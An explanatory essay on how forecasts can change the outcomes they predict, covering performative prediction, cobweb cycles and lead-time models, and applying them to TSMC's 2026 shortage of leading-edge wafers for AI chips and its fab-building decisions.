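# How chip factories, power supply and construction times limit the effect of AI forecasts on their own outcomes

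## How forecasts change outcomes, and why lead times delay the change

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much computing power developers will have in a given year and what their systems will be able to do with it. Investors, companies and governments act on these forecasts. A bank that expects demand for AI to triple lends money for data centres, and a chip maker with the same expectation orders more machines. A government that fears the predicted outcome may restrict AI development. A forecast can therefore change the outcome it describes, as an election poll can.

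A forecast changes outcomes slowly when reacting to it means building things. AI systems run on specialised chips from a small number of factories, and the data centres that house the chips need buildings, transformers and a great deal of electricity. Even if a forecast persuades everyone, nobody can add a chip factory or a power station in a few months. Companies also train language models on text that people have written, and a forecast can't increase the amount that already exists. So an AI forecast can move share prices the same afternoon, but for a year or more it barely changes some of the quantities it is based on.

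A forecast is *reflexive* if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if the outcome moves towards the forecast and self-defeating if the outcome moves away. The *audience response* is what people do because they have read and believed the forecast, such as ordering, investing, cancelling or regulating. *Sensitivity* is how much the outcome at a given date changes when the published forecast changes by one unit. The date matters because the same forecast may have almost no effect on next year's chip output and a large effect on output five years out.

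### Can a published forecast still come true?

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with an invented bank run in 1932. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money while they can. Their withdrawals make the bank insolvent by the end of the next day, so the false rumour becomes true. Merton noted that, by contrast, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

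Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than "reflexive" because it requires the prophecy to begin as "a false definition of the situation". A forecast of strong AI demand might have come true with no readers and still have added to the demand, so it could be reflexive without meeting his definition. In a footnote, he called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour so much that it fails. Later writers repeatedly rediscovered the idea of self-fulfilling prophecy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and the more recent "Barnesian performativity" among its other names.

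Merton wrote that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. A good forecasting record is better evidence of insight when forecasts cannot affect the quantity they predict. When they can, the record is weak evidence, because readers may have made the forecasts come true by acting on them.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the modern field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), retells this argument and the reply to it, which came in two papers published in 1954. Herbert Simon's paper studied election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), studied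 market prices.

Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which the forecaster keeps in a drawer, from public ones, which people hear and act on. Write *ŷ* for the published forecast and *y* for the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1, and let a response function *f* connect them:

*y* = *f*(*ŷ*)

A public forecast *ŷ* comes true if *ŷ* = *f*(*ŷ*), where *f*(*ŷ*) is the outcome once *ŷ* has been announced. Suppose a candidate's vote share is 0.30 plus 0.4 times the share that the polls announce, because some voters like to back a winner. If the polls announce 40%, the candidate gets 46%, but if they announce 50%, the candidate gets 50% and the forecast is correct. A correct forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal, and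 an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to touch that diagonal somewhere.

That proof shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not how to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster must know every equation behind *f*, including how far people will believe the announcement, since each degree of belief gives a different correct number. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

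More recently, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average even where *f* has jumps, provided that the outcomes are bounded and the forecaster may randomise. Suppose an event happens whenever the published probability is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise. Any single forecast will be wrong, but a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between just under and just over one half will be right on average, since the event then happens half the time. These forecasts are useless to a reader, who sees "about 50%" every time when the event is in fact certain or impossible. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly in this sense and explain none of their variation.

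Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on its audience. Palacio-Vera divides the audience into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Trackers cause bank runs, while drivers who leave a road because they expect a jam are hermits, and they make the forecast of a jam wrong. The audience for AI forecasts plausibly contains both. A cloud company that orders chips because it expects its rivals to order them is acting as a tracker. A chip maker that holds back because it expects others to build too much is acting as a hermit.

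### Performative prediction, and a world that answers slowly

Machine learning took up the problem in 2020. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, considered predictive models such as a bank's credit score. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Their framework replaces the response function with a *distribution map* D(θ). Here θ stands for the settings of the published model, and D(θ) for the whole spread of cases and outcomes that the world produces once the model is in use. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

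W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖₂

The left-hand side is the distance between the two resulting worlds, measured by W₁, the "earth mover's distance". This is the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into the other, counting both how much is moved and how far. The right-hand side is the distance between the two models multiplied by a constant ε. If the forecast changes by one unit, the world therefore changes by at most ε. When ε = 0, the world does not react to the forecast, and the problem is ordinary prediction again.

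The same paper illustrates ε with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on a known feature of the coin and partly on the published forecast. If the feature alone makes heads 70% likely and ε = 0, the right forecast is 70%. If ε = 0.2, a forecast of 70% raises the chance of heads to 74%. Revising the forecast to 74% raises the chance to 74.8%, and further revisions settle at 75%, where the forecast matches the actual chance. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*. They prove that repeated revision reaches one if ε is small enough relative to the shape of the penalty for errors, and that it can fail to settle otherwise.

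The stable forecast does not always have the smallest error. In the coin example, a forecaster who minimises squared error would announce about 83%, which pushes the true chance of heads up to about 77%. This announcement is further from the true chance than the stable forecast is, but its average squared error is smaller because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. It can improve a score only where ε is above zero, meaning that the quantity reacts to the forecast.

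ε also grows with the forecast's audience. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner observe in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) that one can think of a traffic app's ε as proportional to its number of users. An AI forecast read by a few hundred specialists has a smaller ε than the same forecast used in a large investor's planning assumptions.

This framework fits forecasts of chips or power imperfectly in two ways. First, it deals with many individual predictions, such as one credit score per applicant, while AI forecasts of total computing power are central announcements about a single aggregate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note this difference between the framework and the economics of the 1950s, and the older form, *y* = *f*(*ŷ*), fits AI forecasts better. Second, the framework does not account for time, because its distribution map has no memory. Publishing the same model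 on two occasions must result in the same world both times, so the map cannot represent anything still under construction.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, filled the second gap. In their version the new state of the world, d′, depends on the old state as well as on the forecast:

d′ = Tr(d; θ)

They call Tr the transition map. In one of their examples, news reaches groups in a population at different speeds, so one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous model, and others to still earlier ones. In another example, each round closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining distance to the eventual response. With δ at one quarter, 25% of that response has happened after one round, 68% after four and 90% after eight. A forecaster who checks after one round would therefore greatly underestimate the forecast's effect.

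A slow response to forecasts can keep them from settling. Brown and colleagues give a case in which the world carries over a share ε of its old state and adds ε times the forecast, and the forecaster always announces the last outcome. Each change of forecast is then 2ε times the one before, so at ε = 0.6 the revisions grow by a fifth every round. They grow because the effects of earlier forecasts are still arriving when the forecaster issues a new one. Without this carryover, the revisions would shrink.

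The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this version as a model of gradual adaptation, in which the goal is to minimise the long-term loss after the world has adjusted to a model that stays in place. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that can depend in any way on the entire history of past models. Construction is an example of this last case, because factory output this year depends on what people believed several years ago and hardly at all on what they believe today.

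### Production lags and the cobweb

Farm economists knew about this delay long before. Arthur Hanau found that hog production in Germany followed past hog prices. Around 1930, Jan Tinbergen, Henry Schultz and Umberto Ricci began the formal theory. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* recounts its history. Ezekiel (1938) brought the earlier work together under the name "cobweb theorem", after the pattern that prices and quantities trace on a supply-and-demand diagram.

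Suppose pig farmers decide how many pigs to breed a year before they sell them. They usually bring 100 pigs to market, but this year disease leaves them with 90. No farmer can raise more in time, so the price rises until buyers want only 90. Farmers expect the high price to last and breed more pigs. When those pigs reach the market a year later, the price drops. The farmers' forecast turns out wrong because they acted on it, and the low price leads them to breed fewer pigs for the following year.

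The swings shrink if buyers' demand reacts to price more strongly than farmers' output does, and grow if output reacts more strongly. If each swing in output produces an opposite swing half as large, the shortfall of 10 becomes a surplus of 5, then a shortfall of 2.5, and the market settles. If the swings stay the same size, shortage and glut alternate forever. If each swing is twice the last, the shortfall of 10 becomes a surplus of 20 and then a shortfall of 40. Ezekiel named these cases convergent, continuous and divergent fluctuation, and extended the analysis to supply lags of two and three periods. A complete cycle lasts twice the lag, according to the encyclopedia article *Cobweb Cycles*. An industry that takes two and a half years to build a plant would therefore go about five years from one shortage to the next.

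The lag in supply does not depend on farmers' expectations. Even perfectly rational farmers who learn of a shortage today have no extra pigs to sell this season. Expectations do matter to the cobweb explanation of price cycles, because farmers should notice after a few rounds that high prices precede low ones. John Muth formalized this objection in his theory of rational expectations, which holds that if people use the information they have, their forecast errors will show no pattern they could have exploited. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), it was still unsettled whether systematic forecast errors or an accumulation of unpredictable shocks better explains real price cycles. Ezekiel himself cautioned that not all commodity cycles are cobwebs.

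A better public forecast might damp the cycle. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild added public price predictions to the cobweb model in 1964. In Rothschild's version, correct predictions make the swings die away, provided the market is stable to begin with, but incorrect predictions keep the market from ever reaching equilibrium, even if farmers only partly believe them.

### A small model of lead time, ramp and slack

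We need a few more terms to describe the delay in a chip or power industry. *Lead time* (L) is the time from a firm order or investment decision to the first usable output. The *ramp* (R) is the time from first output to full output. *Committed capacity* is the capacity that exists or is already under construction when the forecast appears. *Slack* is the extra output owners can get from existing plant by running it harder or converting equipment. The *response horizon* is the earliest date at which decisions made after the forecast can add capacity.

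Output in any year is then the smaller of two numbers:

output = min(demand, capacity)

Capacity at time *t* after the forecast is existing capacity, plus slack, plus the full capacity of new plant multiplied by the share of its ramp completed. That share is zero until the lead time L has passed, then rises as (*t* − L)/R over the ramp period R, and stays at one from *t* = L + R.

Suppose chip factories have a capacity of 100 units a year and slack of 5. The lead time is 2.5 years, about what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, needs for a new factory, and ramping up production takes another 1.5 years. Forecasters who had expected output of 100 now publish a forecast of 125, and everyone believes them. The factory owners use all their slack and order plant for 20 more units on the same day, and buyers will take everything the factories make.

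| Years after the forecast | Gain from slack | Gain from new plant | Total gain | Gain per unit of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column shows the sensitivity. A forecast of 125 is wrong for year one, but people's belief in it makes it exactly right for year four. The gain of 5 in the early years is a maximum, because slack takes time to put to use and a factory that already runs day and night has little of it.

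In the terms used in 1954, the response function for year one is nearly flat, because output stays between 100 and 105 whatever anyone publishes. This removes most of the difficulty that Palacio-Vera raised, since even a forecaster who completely misjudges how far the audience will believe the forecast will be off by at most 5 units as a result. By year four, the same misjudgement can cause an error of up to 25 units.

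Output can grow fast over the next two years even if its sensitivity to the forecast is near zero, as long as the growth comes from committed capacity. For example, if the owners had already been building plant for 10 more units, due to finish within the year, output in year one would rise to 110 regardless of the forecast.

Much of AI forecasting concerns *installed compute*, the total computing capacity of AI chips in place and powered. It reacts to a forecast later than annual output does, because it builds up from several years of output. Over the four years of the example, the forecast adds 35 units to the 400 that would have been produced anyway, with 20 coming from slack and 15 from the new plant as it ramps up. By then annual output has risen by a quarter, but total output since the forecast is just under 9% higher than it would have been.

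The response horizon can also be longer than the lead time, because companies take time to commit. Boards deliberate, lenders want to see contracts, and a single startling forecast seldom persuades a company to spend billions. If this delays the decision by half a year, first output comes at year three instead of two and a half, and full output at four and a half.

Real systems need several inputs at once, and the input in shortest supply, the *binding limit*, sets the total. Suppose chip factories can supply 125 units but there is electricity for only 110. Only 110 units can run, and the other 15 add nothing until somebody connects more power. A forecast that speeds up only an input that isn't binding has no effect on the total, so the total's sensitivity to a forecast depends on which input is binding at that date. Once builders relieve one limit, another becomes binding, perhaps with a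 different lead time.

### Why bad news can travel faster

In the model, output can fall quickly. Ignoring the slack, suppose that buyers want 120 units a year and the plant can make 100. Then someone forecasts that AI will earn less than expected. If demand falls by 20, to 100, output stays at 100 and the only visible change is that the shortage ends. If demand falls by 40, to 80, output drops to 80 at once.

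When an industry can't meet all the demand for its product, a drop in demand reduces output only if it is larger than the unmet demand, and then only by the difference. Bad news therefore has no effect on output while enough unmet demand remains, whereas good news can't raise output until new capacity is built. An industry that has just finished a large expansion no longer has unmet demand, so its output can fall without delay.

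Many manufacturers also have a *backlog*, orders they have accepted but not yet delivered, which can keep output up for longer after demand falls. In the calculation above, unserved buyers went elsewhere. If they wait instead, and the backlog is 30 units when demand falls to 80 a year, the plant can keep making 100 a year for a year and a half. But a forecast bad enough to halve new orders may also lead buyers to cancel old ones, so the protection a backlog gives depends more on deposits and cancellation fees than on the number of orders.

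Governments can cut computing capacity much faster than they can add it. A regulator alarmed by a forecast can order a working data centre to stop this week, but could not get a new one finished this year, however encouraging the forecast. A warning about AI can therefore be self-defeating almost immediately, while an optimistic forecast that depends on new data centres cannot help fulfil itself until they are built.

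Bad news is slow to change the output from new plants. Cancelling a plant before construction starts reduces output only from the date when the plant would have opened. Owners usually finish a plant that is nearly complete, because they have already spent most of the money. The 20 new units in the example start operating between years two and a half and four even if the buyers who prompted them have gone, which is how a shortage turns into a glut in the cobweb model. Ezekiel concluded that even perfect competition contained no "automatic self-regulating mechanism" to keep resources fully employed.

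### What can still move when the quantity cannot

Whether forecasts can change an outcome has little to do with whether the outcome is certain. Sensitivity measures how far the outcome moves with the forecast, and predictability measures how closely anybody can know the outcome in advance. The return of Halley's comet is insensitive to forecasts and predictable. An earthquake is also insensitive, but it is unpredictable on any useful timescale, and it can stop a chip factory whose output for the year had looked settled. The 100 units in the example are what the plant can make if nothing breaks. Conversely, Perdomo showed that an outcome may react strongly to forecasts and still be possible to forecast correctly on average. When forecasts cannot change a quantity, its forecaster has one fewer source of error, but other sources remain.

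When output is fixed, much of the reaction to a forecast shows up in the price. Suppose a forecast raises the amount buyers want at the old price by 20%. If buyers cut their purchases by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, the price must rise by 44% before demand matches supply again. If they cut their purchases by 2% for each 1% rise, the price must rise by just under 10%. Buyers with a great deal of money and no substitute, such as the large AI companies, tend to push prices up a long way, as buyers of memory chips have found.

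The rest of the reaction is *reallocation*, the movement of fixed capacity from one user to another. Suppose AI companies take 40 of the 100 units and phone makers take 60. If the AI companies outbid the phone makers for 10 units, total output stays the same, but AI output rises by a quarter within a few months. So a forecast of total production may have almost no effect on its own outcome, while a forecast of AI production from the same factories can still change its outcome. How much the lead time limits this second effect depends on how much of the capacity AI companies already hold and how easily a production line can switch between products.

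## Leading-edge chip fabrication at TSMC

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes chips that other companies design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD depend on it for AI processors, and Apple and Qualcomm for phone processors. A chip factory, or *fab*, prints many copies of a circuit onto a silicon disc called a wafer and cuts the wafer into chips. The newest generations of the process are called 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre. A smaller number means a later generation, with more transistors in the same area or less power for the same work, but the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip. AI processors come from wafers of these generations, called *leading-edge wafers*.

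In 2026 TSMC could not make enough leading-edge chips. Its customers had the money to buy more, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, agreed that demand was far ahead of supply. The shortage persisted because TSMC had not started building enough fabs two or three years earlier.

### Why a new fab takes years

Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, that the company needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to ramp it up. A new fab therefore produces its first chips two to three years after the decision to build it and reaches full output after three to five.

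To build a chip factory, TSMC has to secure land, put up the building shell, install utilities and fit out a *cleanroom*, a hall with air filtered to keep dust from ruining the circuits, according to *TSMC to Musk* (2026) in the newsletter Culpium. Nobody can install machines until the cleanroom is ready. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, names cleanroom space as the reason TSMC could not simply start more 3-nanometre wafers in 2026.

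The scarcest machines are lithography tools, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. ASML also has lead times. An analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its capacity for 2028. On that call, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottleneck because TSMC plans with its toolmakers well in advance. In October, he described tool supply as tight, according to the Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

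On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei said that the building for the company's second Arizona fab was complete and that tools would go in during the year. He expected volume production in the second half of 2027, at least a year and a half after the building was finished.

The last stage is learning to run the fab well. A wafer passes through about 5,000 steps, and small errors in any of them can spoil chips. Engineers raise the *yield*, the share of chips that work, by finding the causes of defects one after another, so a new fab's early output is small and partly scrap. TSMC has shortened this stage somewhat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026), using AI to help compare machine settings cut the time needed to validate new tools and bring them into volume production by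 more than 20%. TSMC is also ramping up its 2-nanometre process in five fab sections within a year, which lets engineers in one section use what the others have learned. These gains come after the building is finished, so they don't shorten the wait for the cleanroom.

Wei had a motive for stressing how long new fabs take. He told investors there were "no shortcuts" when asked about Terafab, a chip factory project led by Elon Musk. Culpium suggests that TSMC might want to make Musk doubt the project, since extra industry capacity would give customers more bargaining power in a downturn. But the Arizona schedule is consistent with Wei's figures, even though TSMC has had strong commercial reasons to finish that fab quickly.

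Customers can't easily avoid the wait by going to Intel or Samsung, because chip designers fit a leading-edge design closely to one manufacturer's process. Wei said in January that customers need two to three years to learn to use a new process fully and another one to two years to ramp up a product. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 'very nervous' about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter* (2026) concludes that a customer choosing Intel that month would see a meaningful effect around 2028 to 2030. In the short run, a rival's spare capacity therefore helps only customers who prepared for it years ago. Tesla is one of the few that did, and it plans to have chips made by both Samsung and TSMC.

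New process generations take even longer. In July, Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building its capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the generation after 2-nanometre, in 2028. A forecast published in 2026 can influence how many A14 fabs TSMC builds, but comes too late to influence when the process is ready.

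### The 3-nanometre shortage

When TSMC's 3-nanometre process began earning revenue in 2023, its customers were mostly makers of phone and PC chips. AI companies were still using older processes. In 2026 nearly all of them moved to 3-nanometre at once: Nvidia with its Rubin processors, Google with its latest TPUs (the AI chips it designs for itself) and Amazon with Trainium3. Rubin systems also need 3-nanometre central processors and networking chips.

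Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures come from SemiAnalysis's models of chip demand and factory output. TSMC does not publish a breakdown by customer or use, so outsiders cannot check them directly.

TSMC's revenue has shifted in the same direction. High-performance computing rose from 55% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32% to 21%. This is weak support at best, because TSMC's high-performance category includes laptop processors, the percentages cover all generations of chip, and phone sales vary with the season.

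An analyst on the July call said investors assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was higher. Wei would not give a number but called the gap very big. If the investors' assumption is right, demand could fall by 23% to 33% before TSMC had an idle production line. The actual margin is probably smaller, because customers in a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need.

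TSMC has held back from the steep price rises that a shortage on this scale would normally cause. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers could not survive it. Because TSMC does not ration wafers by price, it has to choose which customers get them. In April it denied favouring some customers over others, but Chiam and colleagues call it a "kingmaker" and believe that AI customers are getting clear priority over makers of consumer electronics, because AI chips sell for more and account for most of TSMC's growth.

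### Moving wafers from phones to AI chips

If a phone company cuts its order, TSMC can start AI wafers on the same lines, and the finished chips arrive in months instead of years.

Chiam and colleagues expected some of this to happen. Phone makers had placed their orders for 2026 expecting sales to grow slightly, but rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and sales looked likely to fall by more than 10%. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phones would use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and calculated what AI companies could do with some of them.

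| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers moved | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

Five times as many wafers should make five times as many chips, so the 5% case is probably closer to 0.14 million Rubin GPUs, rounded down. Both cases then give about six GPUs per wafer.

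Though large in number, these processors would add only modestly to the total. AI takes about 60% of 3-nanometre output, so phones use at most about 40%. If phones used all of that 40%, total output would be about 1.1 million wafers, of which AI would use about 650,000. Moving 5% of the phone wafers to AI would then raise its supply by about 3%, and moving 25% would raise it by about 17%. The true percentages are lower because PC processors also use some of the 40%, so total output and AI's part of it must be larger. The extra processors would also need memory and packaging, both of which were scarce.

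AI companies have less to gain from taking over other customers' 3-nanometre wafers as their own share grows. In 2026, giving AI every remaining 3-nanometre wafer would raise its supply of them by two thirds. In 2027, if AI already uses an estimated 86% of these wafers, giving it the rest would add only 16%. Part of the change is voluntary, since phone makers had already planned to move their best chips to the 2-nanometre process. By 2027, there will be few 3-nanometre phone wafers left to redirect to AI in response to a forecast.

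Much of the growth in AI chip production may already come from reallocating capacity from other chips. TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. Over the same period, its combined 5- and 3-nanometre capacity was due to grow by 25% a year, or only 2.4-fold in total. The comparison is rough because some AI wafers in 2022 were made with the older 7-nanometre process, but AI chips must have taken a much larger share of the newest lines.

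### Getting more from existing fabs

TSMC has several ways to make more 3-nanometre wafers without a new building, mainly converting 5-nanometre lines. Conversion is fairly cheap and easy because the 3-nanometre process reuses 85% to 90% of the 5-nanometre tools, and TSMC makes much of its output of both kinds of wafer at one site in Tainan, in southern Taiwan.

However, each converted line stops making 5-nanometre chips, which AI companies also want. Nvidia makes Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, on a version of the 5-nanometre process, and Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. Converting a line that made Blackwell chips replaces older AI processors with better ones, so it adds less computing power than the new 3-nanometre wafers provide on their own.

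TSMC is also using its production lines more fully. Chiam and colleagues expected it to use more than 100% of its 3-nanometre capacity in the second half of 2026. Use can exceed 100% because a fab's rated, or *nameplate*, capacity allows for a normal amount of idle time. TSMC has reduced that time with software that schedules wafers between machines and predicts when a chamber needs cleaning. It also sends wafers to other fabs for some processing steps, which frees the tools that only a 3-nanometre line has.

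The most drastic measure is to close old fabs for their floor space. In April Wei announced plans to wind down two that process smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production. TSMC doesn't usually do this, because an old fab is very profitable once the company has written off the cost of its machines. Culpium thinks the closures were the fastest option Wei had.

TSMC's revenue forecasts give a rough guide to how much these measures have added. In January the company expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30% in dollars. It raised this to above 30% in April, slightly above 40% in July and about 44% in October. The October forecast implies revenue about 11% higher than TSMC expected in January, although no fab it approved in 2026 could have contributed.

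Only part of that 11% can be read as slack, because revenue also rises when customers buy a more expensive mix of wafers, and TSMC may have been cautious in January. The slack in the existing fabs is probably a few per cent, close to the 5 units in 100 assumed in the previous section's small model. Most of the year's growth came from committed capacity. Culpium notes that wafer shipments in the first quarter were 28.1% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth in six years.

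### Why TSMC built too little

TSMC's output in 2026 depends largely on decisions it made between about 2021 and 2024. The AI boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

TSMC's own totals fit this account. The company spent less per year in 2023 and 2024, the first two years after the launch of ChatGPT, than in 2021 and 2022. It spent $167 billion from 2021 to 2025 and $101 billion in the last three of those years, which leaves $66 billion for 2021 and 2022, or $33 billion a year. It spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, so it must have spent about $30 billion in 2023.

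One reason is that TSMC does not take its customers' forecasts at face value. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three companies each honestly expect to win half of a market, a supplier that builds for all three will have 50% too much capacity. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of the whole market and compares it with the sum of its customers' requests.

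The other reason is that building too much would hurt TSMC much more than building too little. A fab's costs are mostly fixed, so a half-empty one loses money for years. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on such a scale would be a disaster for TSMC. Customers bear most of the cost of the wafer shortage, and TSMC made a gross margin of 67.7% during it, in the second quarter of 2026.

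TSMC's planners therefore have an unusual influence over whether AI forecasts come true. Palacio-Vera argued that forecasters must know how far their audience will believe them, and for leading-edge wafers the audience that matters most is TSMC. Even if every investor believed a forecast, it would add no wafers until TSMC believed it too. Investors can help only indirectly, by giving TSMC's customers the money for firm orders.

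Sam Altman's 2024 plans are the best-known case of a forecast that failed this test. In February, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was seeking to raise as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's chip-making capacity. In September, the New York Times reported that he had told TSMC's executives his vision would take $7 trillion and many years, and would include 36 new chip plants. One person briefed on the conversation told the newspaper that the executives found the idea so absurd that they took to calling him a "podcasting bro".

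Their scepticism is understandable. Seven trillion dollars was about 235 times what TSMC spent on plant and equipment in 2024, and Altman did not have the money. He also forecast demand without placing orders, which would have committed TSMC to supplying the chips and made him bear the loss if the demand did not appear.

His forecast of the direction of demand was closer to the truth than the one implied by TSMC's spending at the time. If TSMC had believed even a small part of his forecast in February 2024 and started extra fabs that month, their first wafers would have arrived between early 2026 and early 2027, just as the 3-nanometre shortage set in. But this doesn't make the plan sound, because acting on even a tenth of it could have ruined TSMC if demand had stalled.

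More concrete evidence changed Wei's mind. Before the January call, he spent three or four months questioning cloud companies, the customers of his customers. He said they had shown him how AI was improving their business. He also checked their finances and found that the companies were much richer than TSMC. By July, TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October, it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites, and they came back satisfied.

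These checks link chip supply to the other limits on AI. If TSMC's inspectors had found half-built data centres with no electricity, TSMC would have had good reason to build fewer fabs, and chips would have been scarcer several years later. A power shortage in 2026 could therefore reduce the number of chips in 2029, when enough power might be available.

### What TSMC's decisions in 2026 can change

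Once convinced, TSMC spent heavily. It set its 2026 capital budget at $52 billion to $56 billion in January, pointed to the top of that range in April, and raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. Wei said the main reason for the increase was growing demand and the second was the rising price of tools, so some of the extra money buys no extra capacity. TSMC also says that its newer 2-nanometre process needs substantially more investment than its 3-nanometre process to produce the same number of wafers a month.

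TSMC is also finding it hard to spend the money fast enough. It spent $40.6 billion on capital projects in the first three quarters: $11.1 billion in the first, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. To reach the bottom of its budget range, it must spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, more than in any of the other three. In October it left the budget unchanged, although Wei said customers were still raising their requests.

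TSMC is also building faster. It organises its large sites in phases, each roughly equivalent to a fab. Tom's Hardware reports that the company built or converted nine phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four before. In October Wei said TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction worldwide, including packaging plants, with 13 planned for Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Altman's figure of 36 plants now looks less far-fetched, though nobody is proposing to spend $7 trillion on them.

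In April, TSMC announced three more 3-nanometre fabs, abandoning its long-standing rule of not adding capacity to a generation once it had reached the planned amount. The table gives the dates of the year's main decisions. Where TSMC gave no date, the last column uses Wei's figure of two to three years.

| Announced | Decision | First volume output |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Earlier start for the second Arizona fab | Second half of 2027 |
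| April 2026 | New 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| April 2026 | 3-nanometre process for the second fab in Japan | 2028 |
| July 2026 | A further $100 billion for Arizona, with four or more plants | No date given; mid-2028 to mid-2029 at the earliest |
| October 2026 | Another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| October 2026 | Study of sites in Texas | No decision yet; late 2028 to late 2029 at the earliest |

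Some of these dates seem to contradict Wei. The Tainan fab announced in April is due to begin production within 14 months, and the one announced in October within 20. If a fab takes two to three years to build, TSMC must have started work on these sites well before it announced them, or be using buildings it had intended for something else. TSMC had already completed the second Arizona building and begun construction in Japan on a fab first planned for the 7-nanometre generation.

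Much of what TSMC announced in 2026 was therefore a new use for capacity it had already committed to. This response is faster than the model in the previous section allows for. A company with an empty cleanroom can react to a forecast in about a year and a half, rather than the two to three years needed when starting from an empty site. TSMC could respond faster in future by building more cleanrooms than it has tools to fill, though some would sit idle if demand disappointed.

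As of October, TSMC expects volume production in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. Its previous target, the second half of 2027, already included that quarter, and Tom's Hardware had reported the third-quarter date after TSMC's technology symposium earlier in the year. The gain is about three months. With the building finished and the budget at a record, this is about as much time as money and urgency could save at this stage.

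Rivals have influenced TSMC's plans more than it first admitted. In April Wei said that TSMC builds to meet its customers' demand, not because of competitors. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) was already predicting that TSMC's spending would depend on how much business went elsewhere. In July Wei said that he always considers the competition, and in October he said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

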